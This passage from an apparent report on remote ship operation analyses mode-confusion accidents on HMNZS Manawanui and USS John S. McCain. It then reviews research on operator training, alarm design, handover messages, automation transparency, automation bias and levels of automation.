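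The ship had been holding its course with a little starboard rudder. Without it, the bow began to swing to port, towards the tanker. An officer then ordered a lower speed, and the second sailor moved the slider for the port propeller. The two sliders were normally linked, so moving one moved both, but the transfer had unlinked them. The port propeller slowed to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard one stayed at 87, which made the ship turn faster. This was a second mode error within three minutes, because the effect of moving one slider depended on whether the two sliders were linked.

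The crew regained control of the rudders less than a minute before impact, too late to avoid the collision, which came 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that steering had been available throughout. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to the weak training and procedures. The full findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*, also include the touch-screen design, which made the crew's errors more likely. The console had a large red button that would have returned steering to the helmsman, and the NTSB thinks pressing it would probably have prevented the collision. Nobody pressed it, and according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training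 in fatal McCain collision*, the crew believed that it sent steering to a station at the stern.

That mistake came from not knowing what the system does, so a clearer display of the current mode would not have corrected it. Miller and colleagues report that the helmsman had steered the ship by himself only six times before, and that the petty officer responsible for training sailors on the system had received less than an hour of instruction. The Navy's investigation, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console after a steering failure.

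The captain had also chosen a mode with fewer safeguards. In normal operation, transferring steering required a button press at both stations. In backup manual mode, one station could take the steering alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge. The captain often used the backup mode because he distrusted the system, which had issued 63 alerts that month, mostly about steering and mostly resolved quickly. He wanted more direct control and didn't know that this mode removed the protection against an accidental transfer.

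### Comparing the two accidents

| | HMNZS Manawanui | USS John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew did not know | The autopilot was still on | The steering was at the neighbouring station |
| How it came about | The officer tried to turn without disengaging the autopilot | Someone moved the steering while transferring control of speed |
| What the crew believed | The thrusters had failed | The steering had failed |
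| Time from first symptom to impact | 3 minutes 12 seconds | 3 minutes 19 seconds |
| What would have restored control | Switching to manual steering | Pressing the red button |
| When the crew regained control | Almost ten minutes after impact | Less than a minute before impact |
| Role of fatigue | None, according to the Court | It slowed the crew's response |

In both cases, the crew could have restored control with a single action, even without knowing what was wrong. An order meant to reduce the danger also increased it each time, because the system did only part of what the person giving the order intended.

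The two crews differed mainly in how they lost track of their ship's control settings. On Manawanui, the officer was mistaken about a mode that the ship had entered and left twice in the previous 15 minutes, and a reminder would probably have been enough. On McCain, control moved between two people as a side effect of another task, and each assumed that the other's station was set up correctly. The NTSB criticised the design of McCain's controls. The Court did not include design among its twelve factors for Manawanui, although thrusters that respond to an order for power but not to the direction ordered with it are an obvious trap, which retraining alone would not remove.

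Both ships had several people on the bridge, who could see the ship's heading through the windows and talk to each other, whereas an operator in a remote operation centre may be alone. When a ship does not respond, the remote operator also has to consider whether the radio link has failed or is slow. Someone who supervises several ships can mistake one ship's mode for another's, a version of the carryover effect that Man and Persson describe.

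In the SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime system, some ships are handed to a second crew ashore during an emergency. This adds another risk because control changes hands under pressure, as it did on McCain. Mode confusion therefore seems at least as likely ashore as on board, but two accidents cannot show how often it happens, because investigators rarely hear about crews who notice the wrong mode after ten seconds and carry on.

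### Showing who has control

The first remedy is a display that shows who or what controls the ship. It should list steering and propulsion separately, because different people may control them, and show whether linked controls are still linked. It also has to be where the operator is already looking, because the McCain indicator was correct but neither sailor noticed it in time.

A message is most useful when an order has no effect. If Manawanui's levers had triggered a notice that the autopilot was on and the levers were not steering, the officer would have had about three minutes to act on it. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch to signal a change of mode, since the operator's eyes are often busy. They also warn against relying on the removal of something from the screen to signal a change. In their experiment, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the descent guidance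 symbols had vanished, although they were looking straight at the display.

Designers could go further and let a firm movement of the lever switch the autopilot off, as the brake pedal does with cruise control in a car. This would have prevented the Manawanui grounding if the officer's first order had triggered it. But someone may knock the lever by accident and leave the ship without an autopilot. Miller and colleagues report that Navy technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens on destroyers because stray taps were moving the rudder. For a remote console, a reasonable compromise is to require a large movement held for a second or two, followed by a loud confirmation that the operator now has control of the steering.

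Transfers of control between people need agreement from both sides, with an override for emergencies. McCain's normal mode already worked this way. The lesson for a remote operation centre is that the system should tell operators whenever they switch off this safeguard.

The US Navy also decided to change the hardware by replacing the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in 2020. Everyone nearby can see a physical lever's position, but as the Manawanui case showed, that position indicates what someone has ordered, not whether the ship is doing it.

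### Checking the mode first

The second remedy is a fixed rule for what to do when a ship does not respond. For a remote operator, it could have four steps:

1. Read the mode and the station in control aloud.
2. Take manual control at your own console, whatever the display shows.
3. Check that the picture and data from the ship are current.
4. If the ship still does not respond, treat it as a breakdown and reduce power.

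Reading the mode indicator aloud slows the operator by a second or two, but makes it harder to glance at the indicator without taking it in. The second step, checking the ship's response, covers cases in which the display is wrong or the operator misreads it. The operator should not add power until the ship responds, because nobody yet knows which way the thrust will push it.

An operator who is fairly sure that something has broken may see the mode check as a waste of time. A short calculation shows why it usually isn't. Suppose that checking the mode takes 5 seconds and looking for a mechanical fault takes 60, and that one of the two will reveal the cause. If *p* is the chance that the mode is to blame, the average time to find the cause is:

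> checking the mode first = 5 + (1 − *p*) × 60 seconds
>
> looking for a fault first = 60 + *p* × 5 seconds

If the operator thinks a fault is four times as likely as a wrong mode, the probability of a wrong mode, *p*, is 20%. Finding the problem then takes an average of 53 seconds if the operator checks the mode first and 61 seconds if they look for a fault first. Because the mode check is twelve times as quick, it is worth doing first whenever *p* is above about 8%, even if it will usually find nothing. The check times are invented, but the result depends mainly on their ratio.

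Checking the mode first helps most when the mode is wrong, because the operator finds out after 5 seconds instead of 65. The crew of Manawanui had 192 seconds, enough to check the mode first or later, but they never reached the check. Missing the check is the more common danger when people know a rule only from a card.

### Drills with unannounced mode changes

People have to practise the check until they do it without being reminded. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots need to learn how to operate the automation as well as how it works. This means practising mode changes in realistic situations throughout a career, because the situations that expose a gap in understanding come up too rarely to learn from on the job. McCain's helmsman could remember splitting the controls only once or twice before the night of the collision.

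In one possible drill, a remote operator supervises three simulated ships and steers one around a ferry. A few minutes later, the instructor puts that ship back into autopilot, with the usual indication on the screen but no announcement. A fishing boat then appears ahead. The operator orders a turn, but the ship does not respond. The instructor records how long the operator takes to find the cause, and whether they add power or call for help in the meantime.

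In other sessions the same symptom should have a different cause, such as a colleague's console that has taken control, a frozen link or a real thruster failure. Operators who train only on mode changes would learn to blame the mode every time and be slow to recognise a real breakdown. The instructor should also sometimes have a colleague give the operator a wrong diagnosis, since the officers who joined the bridge of Manawanui had to recognise that the diagnosis they were given was wrong.

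Remote operation centres have a training advantage over ships because they can feed simulated ships to a spare console at any time without putting a vessel at risk. Manawanui's crew, by contrast, gave up a drill because the reef was too close. Training at a spare console works only if the simulator, unlike the Watchkeeper crew's, can reproduce the situations operators need to practise, including the real system's mode changes.

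### Competence requirements for remote operators

A drill helps only the operators who take part in it, so a centre also needs rules about who may take control of a ship. The international convention on training and certification (STCW) sets standards for seafarers serving on board. An STCW certificate is good evidence that someone can read traffic and apply the collision regulations, but not that they know the modes of a particular remote control system. In the NTNU ferry experiment, certified navigators did no better than gamers.

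Neither naval investigation dealt with operators ashore, but their recommendations apply to them with few changes. After the McCain collision, the NTSB asked the Navy to require "demonstrated proficiency in all system functions", including transfers of control between all bridge stations. The Court of Inquiry recommended setting minimum qualifications for every position, with written standards for assessment and dates for renewal, and checking people's records before posting them to a ship. For a remote operation centre, this suggests five requirements:

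- Operators hold an endorsement for each type of ship and control system that they supervise.
- They earn it by recovering control in a simulator, including after an unannounced mode change. Attending a course is not enough.
- The endorsement lapses after a set time, and after any software update that changes what a control does.
- Supervisors and anyone else who may take over in an emergency meet the same standard.
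- The system refuses control to anyone without a current endorsement, except in an emergency.

The requirement about software updates comes from McCain, where the manual on board was three years out of date. The system also varied from ship to ship as the manufacturer improved it, which added to the problem. New Zealand's navy has a similar problem, and its chief said after the final report that sailors have to adapt to new procedures each time they change ships. A sailor changes ships every year or two, but a remote operator may do so several times an hour. A centre can reduce what its operators have to learn by giving every ship the same modes, mode names and button for taking control.

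These requirements cost money and limit who can work a shift. A centre with four types of ship would need to keep each operator current on all four, or restrict some operators to certain ships. With that restriction, when several ships need help at once, the only free operator could lack an endorsement for one of them, and centres will be tempted to grant waivers. Manawanui sailed even though the captain, the supervisor and the officer in charge all lacked a valid endorsement.

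### Evidence that the training works

The evidence for this training comes mostly from accidents in which it was missing, which is weaker than evidence from a trial comparing operators with and without it. Neither the NTSB nor the Court tested whether its recommendations reduce mode errors. The US Navy says it has improved training on the destroyers' navigation system, but it was also replacing the controls, so it would be unclear which change caused any fall in errors.

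Sarter and Woods's experiment provides some indirect evidence that practice may reduce mode errors in routine tasks. Five of the six pilots who were just finishing their training on the aircraft forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, although the experienced pilots may also have differed in ways other than practice.

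Experience helped much less in emergencies. The two groups differed clearly on only three other tasks, and aborting a takeoff was not one of them. This fits the idea that people learn from what they do often, since an airline pilot can fly for years without aborting a takeoff at 40 knots. The result supports drilling rare situations over adding hours of ordinary supervision, but does not prove that the drills work.

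A direct test would be fairly easy to run. If half of untrained operators fail to find a wrong mode in time and drills reduce this to a fifth, a trial would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more operators than most centres employ, so several would have to pool their results. They should test people some months after the drills, in a situation that nobody has practised, because finding the wrong mode the day after a lesson on wrong modes would be weak evidence that the drills work.

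## Designing alarms, handover messages and decision support

In an emergency, even a well-trained operator starts with the information in the alarm and the first message. Designers decide when the alarm sounds, what the message contains, how much of the automation's reasoning appears beside it and whether the system recommends an action. Each choice can save or waste the operator's time, and researchers have tested only some of them.

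### When to warn

An earlier alarm gives the operator more time, but the automation has to predict further ahead to raise it. Those predictions are less accurate, so it sounds more alarms about ships that would have passed safely.

In a simulator study by researchers in Norway, seven navigators each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight situations based on real ferry traffic in a fjord three to four nautical miles wide. An alert called the navigator to the bridge, where a chart showed the ship's planned manoeuvre. The ship began the manoeuvre one to two minutes later unless the navigator took control. The researchers chose this window because they expected earlier alerts to bring more false and missed alarms. They did not test other windows, so the study does not show that one to two minutes is best. This window is well below the 2.9 minutes that captains estimated they need in an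 emergency.

Two ships meeting head-on at a combined 30 knots can illustrate the drawback of an earlier alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds when the automation predicts that the ships will pass within half a nautical mile of each other. The prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nautical miles for every minute left until the ships meet, which is roughly the effect of being unsure of the other ship's course by 11 degrees. Suppose also that one approaching ship in 100 is on a collision course and the other 99 will pass one nautical mile away.

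| Distance at the alarm | Operators who are late | Dangerous ships that set off the alarm | Safe ships that set off the alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 38% | 90% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 nautical miles | 9% | 79% | 11% | 7% |
| 5 nautical miles | 2% | 68% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 nautical miles | 0.6% | 60% | 20% | 3% |

With the alarm set at 6 miles, hardly any operators are late, but 97% of the alarms are false. The size of the errors is invented, and a real system may do better. Still, when real danger is rare, most alarms will be false unless the automation is extremely accurate.

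False alarms waste seconds and also make people stop taking the system seriously. The captain of the John S. McCain, for example, had come to distrust a steering system that kept issuing alerts. Captains already rate bridge alarms poorly.

### Staged warnings

Designers can avoid choosing a single distance by warning in stages. For the two ships in the example, the stages could be:

1. At 6 miles, the chart highlights the other ship without a sound. The operator can look at it when convenient.
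2. At 4 miles, if the automation still predicts a close pass, an alarm sounds and the full message appears with a countdown.
3. When the countdown ends, a different sound tells the operator that the ship has started its own manoeuvre.

The first stage can be wrong most of the time without doing much harm, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. An operator who looks at it has started to notice and understand the situation before the alarm sounds. The automation also repeats its prediction as the ships approach, so it will often detect a dangerous ship at 4 miles that it missed at 6. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (2024) applies staged warnings to river and canal traffic.

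A warning that keeps coming back should also move up a stage. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the four diesel generators of the cruise ship Viking Sky set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. Each cleared within seconds, and the ship sailed on towards an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast with 1,373 people aboard. That afternoon, in a storm, the generators shut down and the ship lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the generators. A single alarm that clears by itself may mean little, but software could easily have pointed out the pattern of 18 in four hours.

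The right moment for the alarm also depends on what the operator is doing. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, suggests giving each operator a "readiness level" for each period of a shift. An operator following one ship closely may be ready in seconds, but one who has been busy with another ship may need minutes. If the automation has the operator's current level, it can sound the alarm earlier when the operator is busy.

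### What the first message should say

Once the alarm sounds, the operator needs to know what the hazard is, how much time is left, which mode the ship is in and what it will do if nobody responds. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", a window that opens automatically with the alarm. It should let the operator see the situation at a glance, show the automation's interpretation and planned action, and offer simple ways to overrule the automation. Porathe intends the display for decisions about the next one to ten minutes. If only seconds remain, he thinks the automation should act alone.

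In his 2023 sketch of the display, an icon shows the type of encounter and how the other ship would look from the bridge. A short text gives the automation's assessment of the situation, for example that the other ship should give way. Shrinking pie charts count down to the ship's own manoeuvre. The display also shows the weather and alternative manoeuvres that the operator can choose with a click.

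The countdown may be the most valuable part, because in the earlier calculation of when to act, showing operators their deadline helped more than giving them a better picture of the situation. But an emergency has several deadlines, so the designer has to label which one is on the screen. In the fjord example, an operator who sees "3:00", the time left to order a turn, may be startled when the ship begins stopping on its own after one minute. The countdown should therefore run to whatever happens first, which is usually the ship's own action.

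Porathe's list of contents has no separate entry for the current mode. The loss of Manawanui, whose crew did not realise that the autopilot was on, is a good reason to add one.

The last item is what the ship will do if nobody answers. Porathe argues that the automation must always have a plan and must never just pass the ship to an unprepared operator. Viking Sky's generators shut down automatically to prevent damage when sheltered water was about half an hour away, and apparently nobody on board had a choice. Porathe suggests that a message in such a case should offer a button to defer the shutdown, while still showing the oil pressure and engine temperatures. The message has to appear before the shutdown, or the operator can't use the button.

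All of this depends on the automation assessing the situation correctly. Porathe points out that the display will not appear if the automation has not detected the problem, and will show irrelevant information if the diagnosis is wrong. A wrong message may be worse than an alarm with no explanation, because an operator who has been given an explanation has less reason to look for another. The message should appear beside the camera picture and the radar so that the operator can check it against them.

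Porathe's two papers set out concepts and report no tests. He did the 2021 work at his desk during the pandemic, without interviewing any operators. Other researchers have tested some of the parts:

| Part of the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Request to take control | In the NTNU ferry experiment, it made operators less likely to be late when time was short |
| The ship's planned route | The Norwegian navigators all had it, so there is no comparison without it |
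| Reasons for the plan | Simulator experiments with navigators, with mixed results |
| Alternative manoeuvres | Opinions from four officers |
| Countdown, hazard icon and weather | No test in either of Porathe's papers |

### Showing the automation's reasoning

Transparency about what the automation is doing, and why, should help an operator judge whether a planned turn is right. van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a radar display that shows a system's reasoning in three layers:

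| Layer | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next three steps, such as a 12-degree turn to starboard, and whether the ship will give way |
| Analysis | Which ships pose the most risk, what kind of encounter each one is, and where there is room to manoeuvre |
| Input | Every ship the system has detected, how it has classified each one, and the state of the sensors |

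The display's layers show the system's steps in reverse order. The minimum version shows only the decision, the next adds the analysis, and the fullest also adds the input. The designers reasoned that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then how it reached its decision.

The researchers prepared 70 traffic situations to test the display. The ship could turn either way in the simple situations, while in the complex ones other vessels or objects such as buoys blocked some of its options. None of the situations involved bad weather, a technical failure or more than one conflict at a time, so even the complex ones were easier than many real emergencies.

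The experiment, with 34 navigators, is part of van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that transparency is an important condition for safe supervision. The workload result is encouraging because the usual objection to showing more information is that it overloads people. But people can take longer over a decision without feeling more burdened. The thesis's summary of the results does not include response times or identify which layers helped, so it is not enough to judge whether the fullest display is worth having in an emergency.

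Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, report less consistent benefits. They showed nautical students and licensed navigators several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and measured situation awareness with an established questioning technique. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen. But the layers did not improve every part of situation awareness, and participants tended to make passive decisions. Letting the ship carry on is right if its plan is good, but a display that makes people comfortable with a bad plan is dangerous.

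Transparency may also help less when the automation does more. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on operating an industrial plant. Transparency helped in the two where the automation handled individual components, but not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures. A ship that avoids traffic by itself is closer to the third case.

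### Explaining one manoeuvre against another

A shorter kind of explanation answers the question an experienced officer would probably ask, which is why the ship chose this manoeuvre instead of the obvious alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a system that does this. Its collision-avoidance software gives each possible manoeuvre a cost, made up of components such as collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and changes of course. The software picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. It then explains the choice by naming a single component:

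> component to name = the one for which (cost of the alternative − cost of the chosen manoeuvre) is largest

With some invented costs, the comparison could look like this:

| Component | Chosen turn | Staying on the original route |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 1 |
| Change of course | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

The largest difference is in collision risk, so the system would show the operator how much closer the other ship would pass on the original route. The operator reads one line instead of seven, one for each component in the real software. But the method can only present an advantage of the chosen manoeuvre, not its disadvantages. The explanation also cannot include a boat that the sensors have missed.

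Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced officers in four recorded encounters. The officers found the explanations useful for understanding the software, especially when several ships were involved. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three of the four officers rejected the same manoeuvre, proposed for a head-on meeting with two ships, because they wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a different one. The software could not do that, so no explanation of how it scored manoeuvres would have answered their objection.

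The officers could pause and rewind the recordings, so the study did not measure how fast they decided. Their ratings suggested that explanations added to their workload. One officer ignored the explanation in the simplest encounter because the planned track made the reason obvious. Another expected explanations to shorten reaction times in complex traffic. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest showing explanations only when the operator asks for them.

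### Whether the operator has time for an explanation

An explanation takes seconds to read but may save the operator from working out the same thing alone. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis in which transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a moderate amount. On average, it seems to save more time than it takes. But that average covers many kinds of task, and an operator with under a minute has little time to spare for an explanation that doesn't help.

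The calculation of when to act gives a rough estimate of how much an explanation must improve the diagnosis to justify the time spent reading it. With a poor display and a deadline somewhere within a minute, the operator did best by acting after 11 seconds, with a 71% chance of a correct diagnosis. If an explanation delays the action by five seconds, it has to raise that chance to about 79% to make up for the delay. If the deadline is somewhere within five minutes, raising it to 73% is more than enough. This suggests showing only the ship's decision when a minute or less is left, with the reasons one click away, and showing the reasons at once when there is more time.

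Zhang and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which the system estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. They reviewed 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, where such adjustments would matter most. But a display that changes with the operator's estimated state could itself confuse them, and a fixed rule based on the time left is easier to learn and test.

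Operators can also learn some of the reasons for a system's advice in training, without taking up time during the emergency. In an online experiment, Pharmer and colleagues had 72 psychology students do a simplified task in which they steered a ship clear of another with advice from a computer. They told the students in advance that the computer took the collision regulations into account. The regulations usually favoured a turn to the right, but sometimes a left turn was better overall. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier version in which the computer did not consider the regulations. The software and the instructions changed together, so either could explain the difference.

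### Recommended actions and automation bias

A message can also recommend what to do. This saves the operator the slowest step if the recommendation is right, but the operator may follow it even if it is wrong. Following wrong recommendations is part of what psychologists call automation bias, the habit of relying on automated cues instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithms in hiring, quotes the standard definition, which covers two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, such as a boat that set off no alarm. They make a commission error when they follow bad advice, such as a recommendation to turn towards shallow water.

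The second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues tested commission errors in a maritime task. Fifty-six students watched two ships approach each other. After 16 seconds, the computer recommended a turn or told them to stay on course, and they had eight seconds to respond. A quarter of the recommended turns were in the wrong direction. The students followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

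Someone who followed every recommendation to turn would have gone the right way 75% of the time. The students, who judged each recommendation themselves, did so at most 67% of the time because they rejected more good advice than bad. Asking a person to approve each recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily make the result safer.

Half the students also saw how confident the computer was in its advice, and it made no significant difference. The numbers themselves may be one reason:

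| Difficulty of the encounter | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% |

A student who saw a confidence score of 68% in one encounter and 77% in another had little reason to treat them differently, although the advice was far more reliable in the second. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing confidence scores, but it does show that designers should not expect a score to help unless it clearly separates good advice from bad.

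Following the supposedly wrong advice was safer by the measure that matters most in an emergency, the distance between ships. The computer scored each turn on safety, efficiency and the collision regulations together. Ships passed about 57 pixels apart when students followed the advice it scored as wrong, and about 21 pixels apart when they rejected it. The experiment therefore shows how readily people accept advice that its designers consider wrong, but not that accepting it causes collisions. The participants were also students at home computers, with only points at stake.

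The Norwegian simulator study gives better evidence about navigators because some of the ship's planned manoeuvres were dangerous or poor. Independent experts had judged beforehand which situations needed an intervention, and the results imply that half did. Navigators intervened too late or not at all in at least 5 of the 28 runs that needed an intervention, and they made the same number of unnecessary interventions. One navigator took control in seven of the eight situations and another in only two.

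In one situation, five of the seven navigators took control although the ship's plan was fine. Two of them then came dangerously close to another vessel without realising it, and said afterwards that they had handled the situation well. Navigators can therefore make things worse by overriding a good plan, as well as by trusting a bad one. Several who intervened unnecessarily said they only wanted the manoeuvre to start sooner. A button that starts the planned manoeuvre immediately would have let them do this without taking control.

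Research outside shipping suggests that experience only partly protects people from wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to rely on the rest. An operator whose ship has handled hundreds of encounters well is in a similar position.

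Time pressure increases this reliance. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people two photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants gave their own answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system's help improved accuracy most when they had only two seconds. Wrong answers from the system lowered accuracy at every time limit. As in the ship-steering task, people with the system's help did worse on average than the system alone.

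These results favour having the automation recommend an action when less than a minute remains, provided it is usually right in that kind of situation, because a hurried operator without advice would probably make more mistakes. The case for a recommendation is much weaker when the automation has alerted the operator because it cannot handle the situation. It should then present the options without ranking them, since the ranking would come from the same calculation that has just failed.

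A second person is a limited safeguard against automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, summarises earlier flight-simulator research in which crews were as prone to the bias as single pilots. People told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those given no such instruction. A remote operation centre could train operators to verify recommendations by mixing wrong ones with right ones. The message can also help by naming one thing for the operator to check before accepting, such as whether the water is clear in the recommended direction.

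### What mariners think of AI support

In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed captains, officers, pilots and students about an AI assistant for collision avoidance. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. They looked at still images of one clear and one ambiguous encounter, first without the assistant and then with its decision and the factors behind it.

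Most respondents were fairly positive about the assistant. They generally disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on statements expressing trust. Trust was about the same in both encounters, and neither age nor time at sea made a significant difference. Respondents thought the assistant could save time and give young officers confidence. They worried that faulty sensors would produce bad advice, that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves, and that the bridge would have even more alarms and distractions.

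These are useful warnings from people who know the work, but the survey measured their attitudes, not their performance. Respondents said they had rarely changed their minds after seeing the assistant's advice, but they had little reason to, since it was always correct and usually matched what they had already decided. The survey does not show how they would respond to a wrong recommendation with thirty seconds left.

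Other studies have found that what people say about automation is only loosely related to how they use it. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, differences in trust explained only about 20% of the variation in how often students followed the advice. The Norwegian navigators who felt they understood the ship's reasoning were no better at knowing when to intervene. A designer who asks operators whether they like a new display should therefore also measure how they use it.

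### A worked handover message

In the fjord example, one of the operator's three ships detects a drifting fishing boat. Suppose that there is also a ferry on the ship's port side. A poor message would be:

> ALARM 0417: OBJECT DETECTED. AUTONOMOUS NAVIGATION LIMITED. MANUAL INTERVENTION REQUIRED.

The operator has to find out which ship has the problem, what the object is and how long there is to act. "Manual intervention required" also suggests that the ship will do nothing by itself, and that the levers on the console will work. Both may be false. A better version would be:

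> **SHIP 2: COLLISION RISK**
>
> Small boat dead ahead, 1 nautical mile. Probably drifting.
>
> **Ship will start to stop in 0:50**
>
> Autopilot is steering. Your levers are off.
>
> Suggested: turn to starboard. Ferry on port side. Check camera for small boats to starboard.
>
> Buttons: Turn to starboard / Stop now / Take manual control

At four words a second, an operator needs about 13 seconds to read the whole message, but only five to read the ship, the hazard and the countdown. These come first so that an operator who stops there still knows the most urgent facts. The countdown starts at 50 seconds because the ship has to begin stopping just under a minute after the alarm. When the countdown reaches zero, the message should change to show that the ship is stopping and list the orders that will still work.

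The line about the levers prevents the mistake made on Manawanui. If the operator presses "Turn to starboard", the autopilot makes the turn, so the turn is less likely to fail because of a wrong mode or a slow link. "Take manual control" comes last because it gives the operator the most to do.

The message explains the turn to starboard in four words, which is about as much explanation as the operator has time for. It also names the check that the sensors are least able to make, since they may miss a small boat close to the shore. Saying that the fishing boat is "probably" drifting gives the operator a reason to look at it again before pressing the button. If the boat starts its engine and moves to starboard, the suggested turn could cause the collision.

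## Choosing the level of automation and what the ship does if the operator is late

In the fjord example, the ship begins stopping by itself if the operator does not answer within 50 seconds. The designer could instead have made it wait for approval, or carry on until someone gave an order. A ship that does more by itself depends less on a quick answer, but its operator gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, and so may cope worse when the automation fails.

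### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument as three ironies:

- The more advanced the automation is, the more the operator's contribution matters.
- Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support.
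- Companies install automation because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to work out what has gone wrong. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that physical skills fade without use, and that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture, whereas the operator in the fjord has three minutes at most.

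Having operators watch more closely is not a realistic solution. *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's point that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. In the NTNU ferry experiment, 30 minutes of monitoring had only minor effects on performance, but the experiment ended at about that limit. Operators therefore have to rely on an alarm, and they may not notice if it fails.

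Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, measured part of this loss. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that makes decisions from stored rules), then made the system fail. People took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is that people who only check decisions process information more passively than people who make them. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Skills fade over months or years, so a laboratory experiment like this is better evidence about attention than about skill.

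### More automation helps until it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two levels of automation. At higher levels, operators performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse once it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

| Measure | Average correlation with level of automation |
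|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

These are rank correlations. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every step up went with a lower one. They measure how consistently scores rise or fall with automation but not by how much, so a designer cannot use them to work out how many seconds later an operator will respond.

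The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments comparing automation that only gave information with automation that also chose or carried out the action. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. On a ship, this suggests that automating the radar watch has little downside for the operator, while automating the choice of manoeuvre may have a large one. But the −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, both by researchers who co-wrote the meta-analysis. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

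In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an earlier experiment with 30 people, participants recovered worst when the machine had been carrying out the actions, whereas automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness. Both this result and the previous one indicate that people recover poorly if they have had no part in the task, but the two differ on which part matters most.

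### The dispute over realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight professional crews used a computerised procedure system at four levels of automation. In each scenario, the crew had to deal with a valve that stuck open. More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well they did this, and their situation awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

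Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the automation did not. A support system that keeps working could easily improve the response to a fault elsewhere.
- The test of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch at higher levels of automation.
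- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

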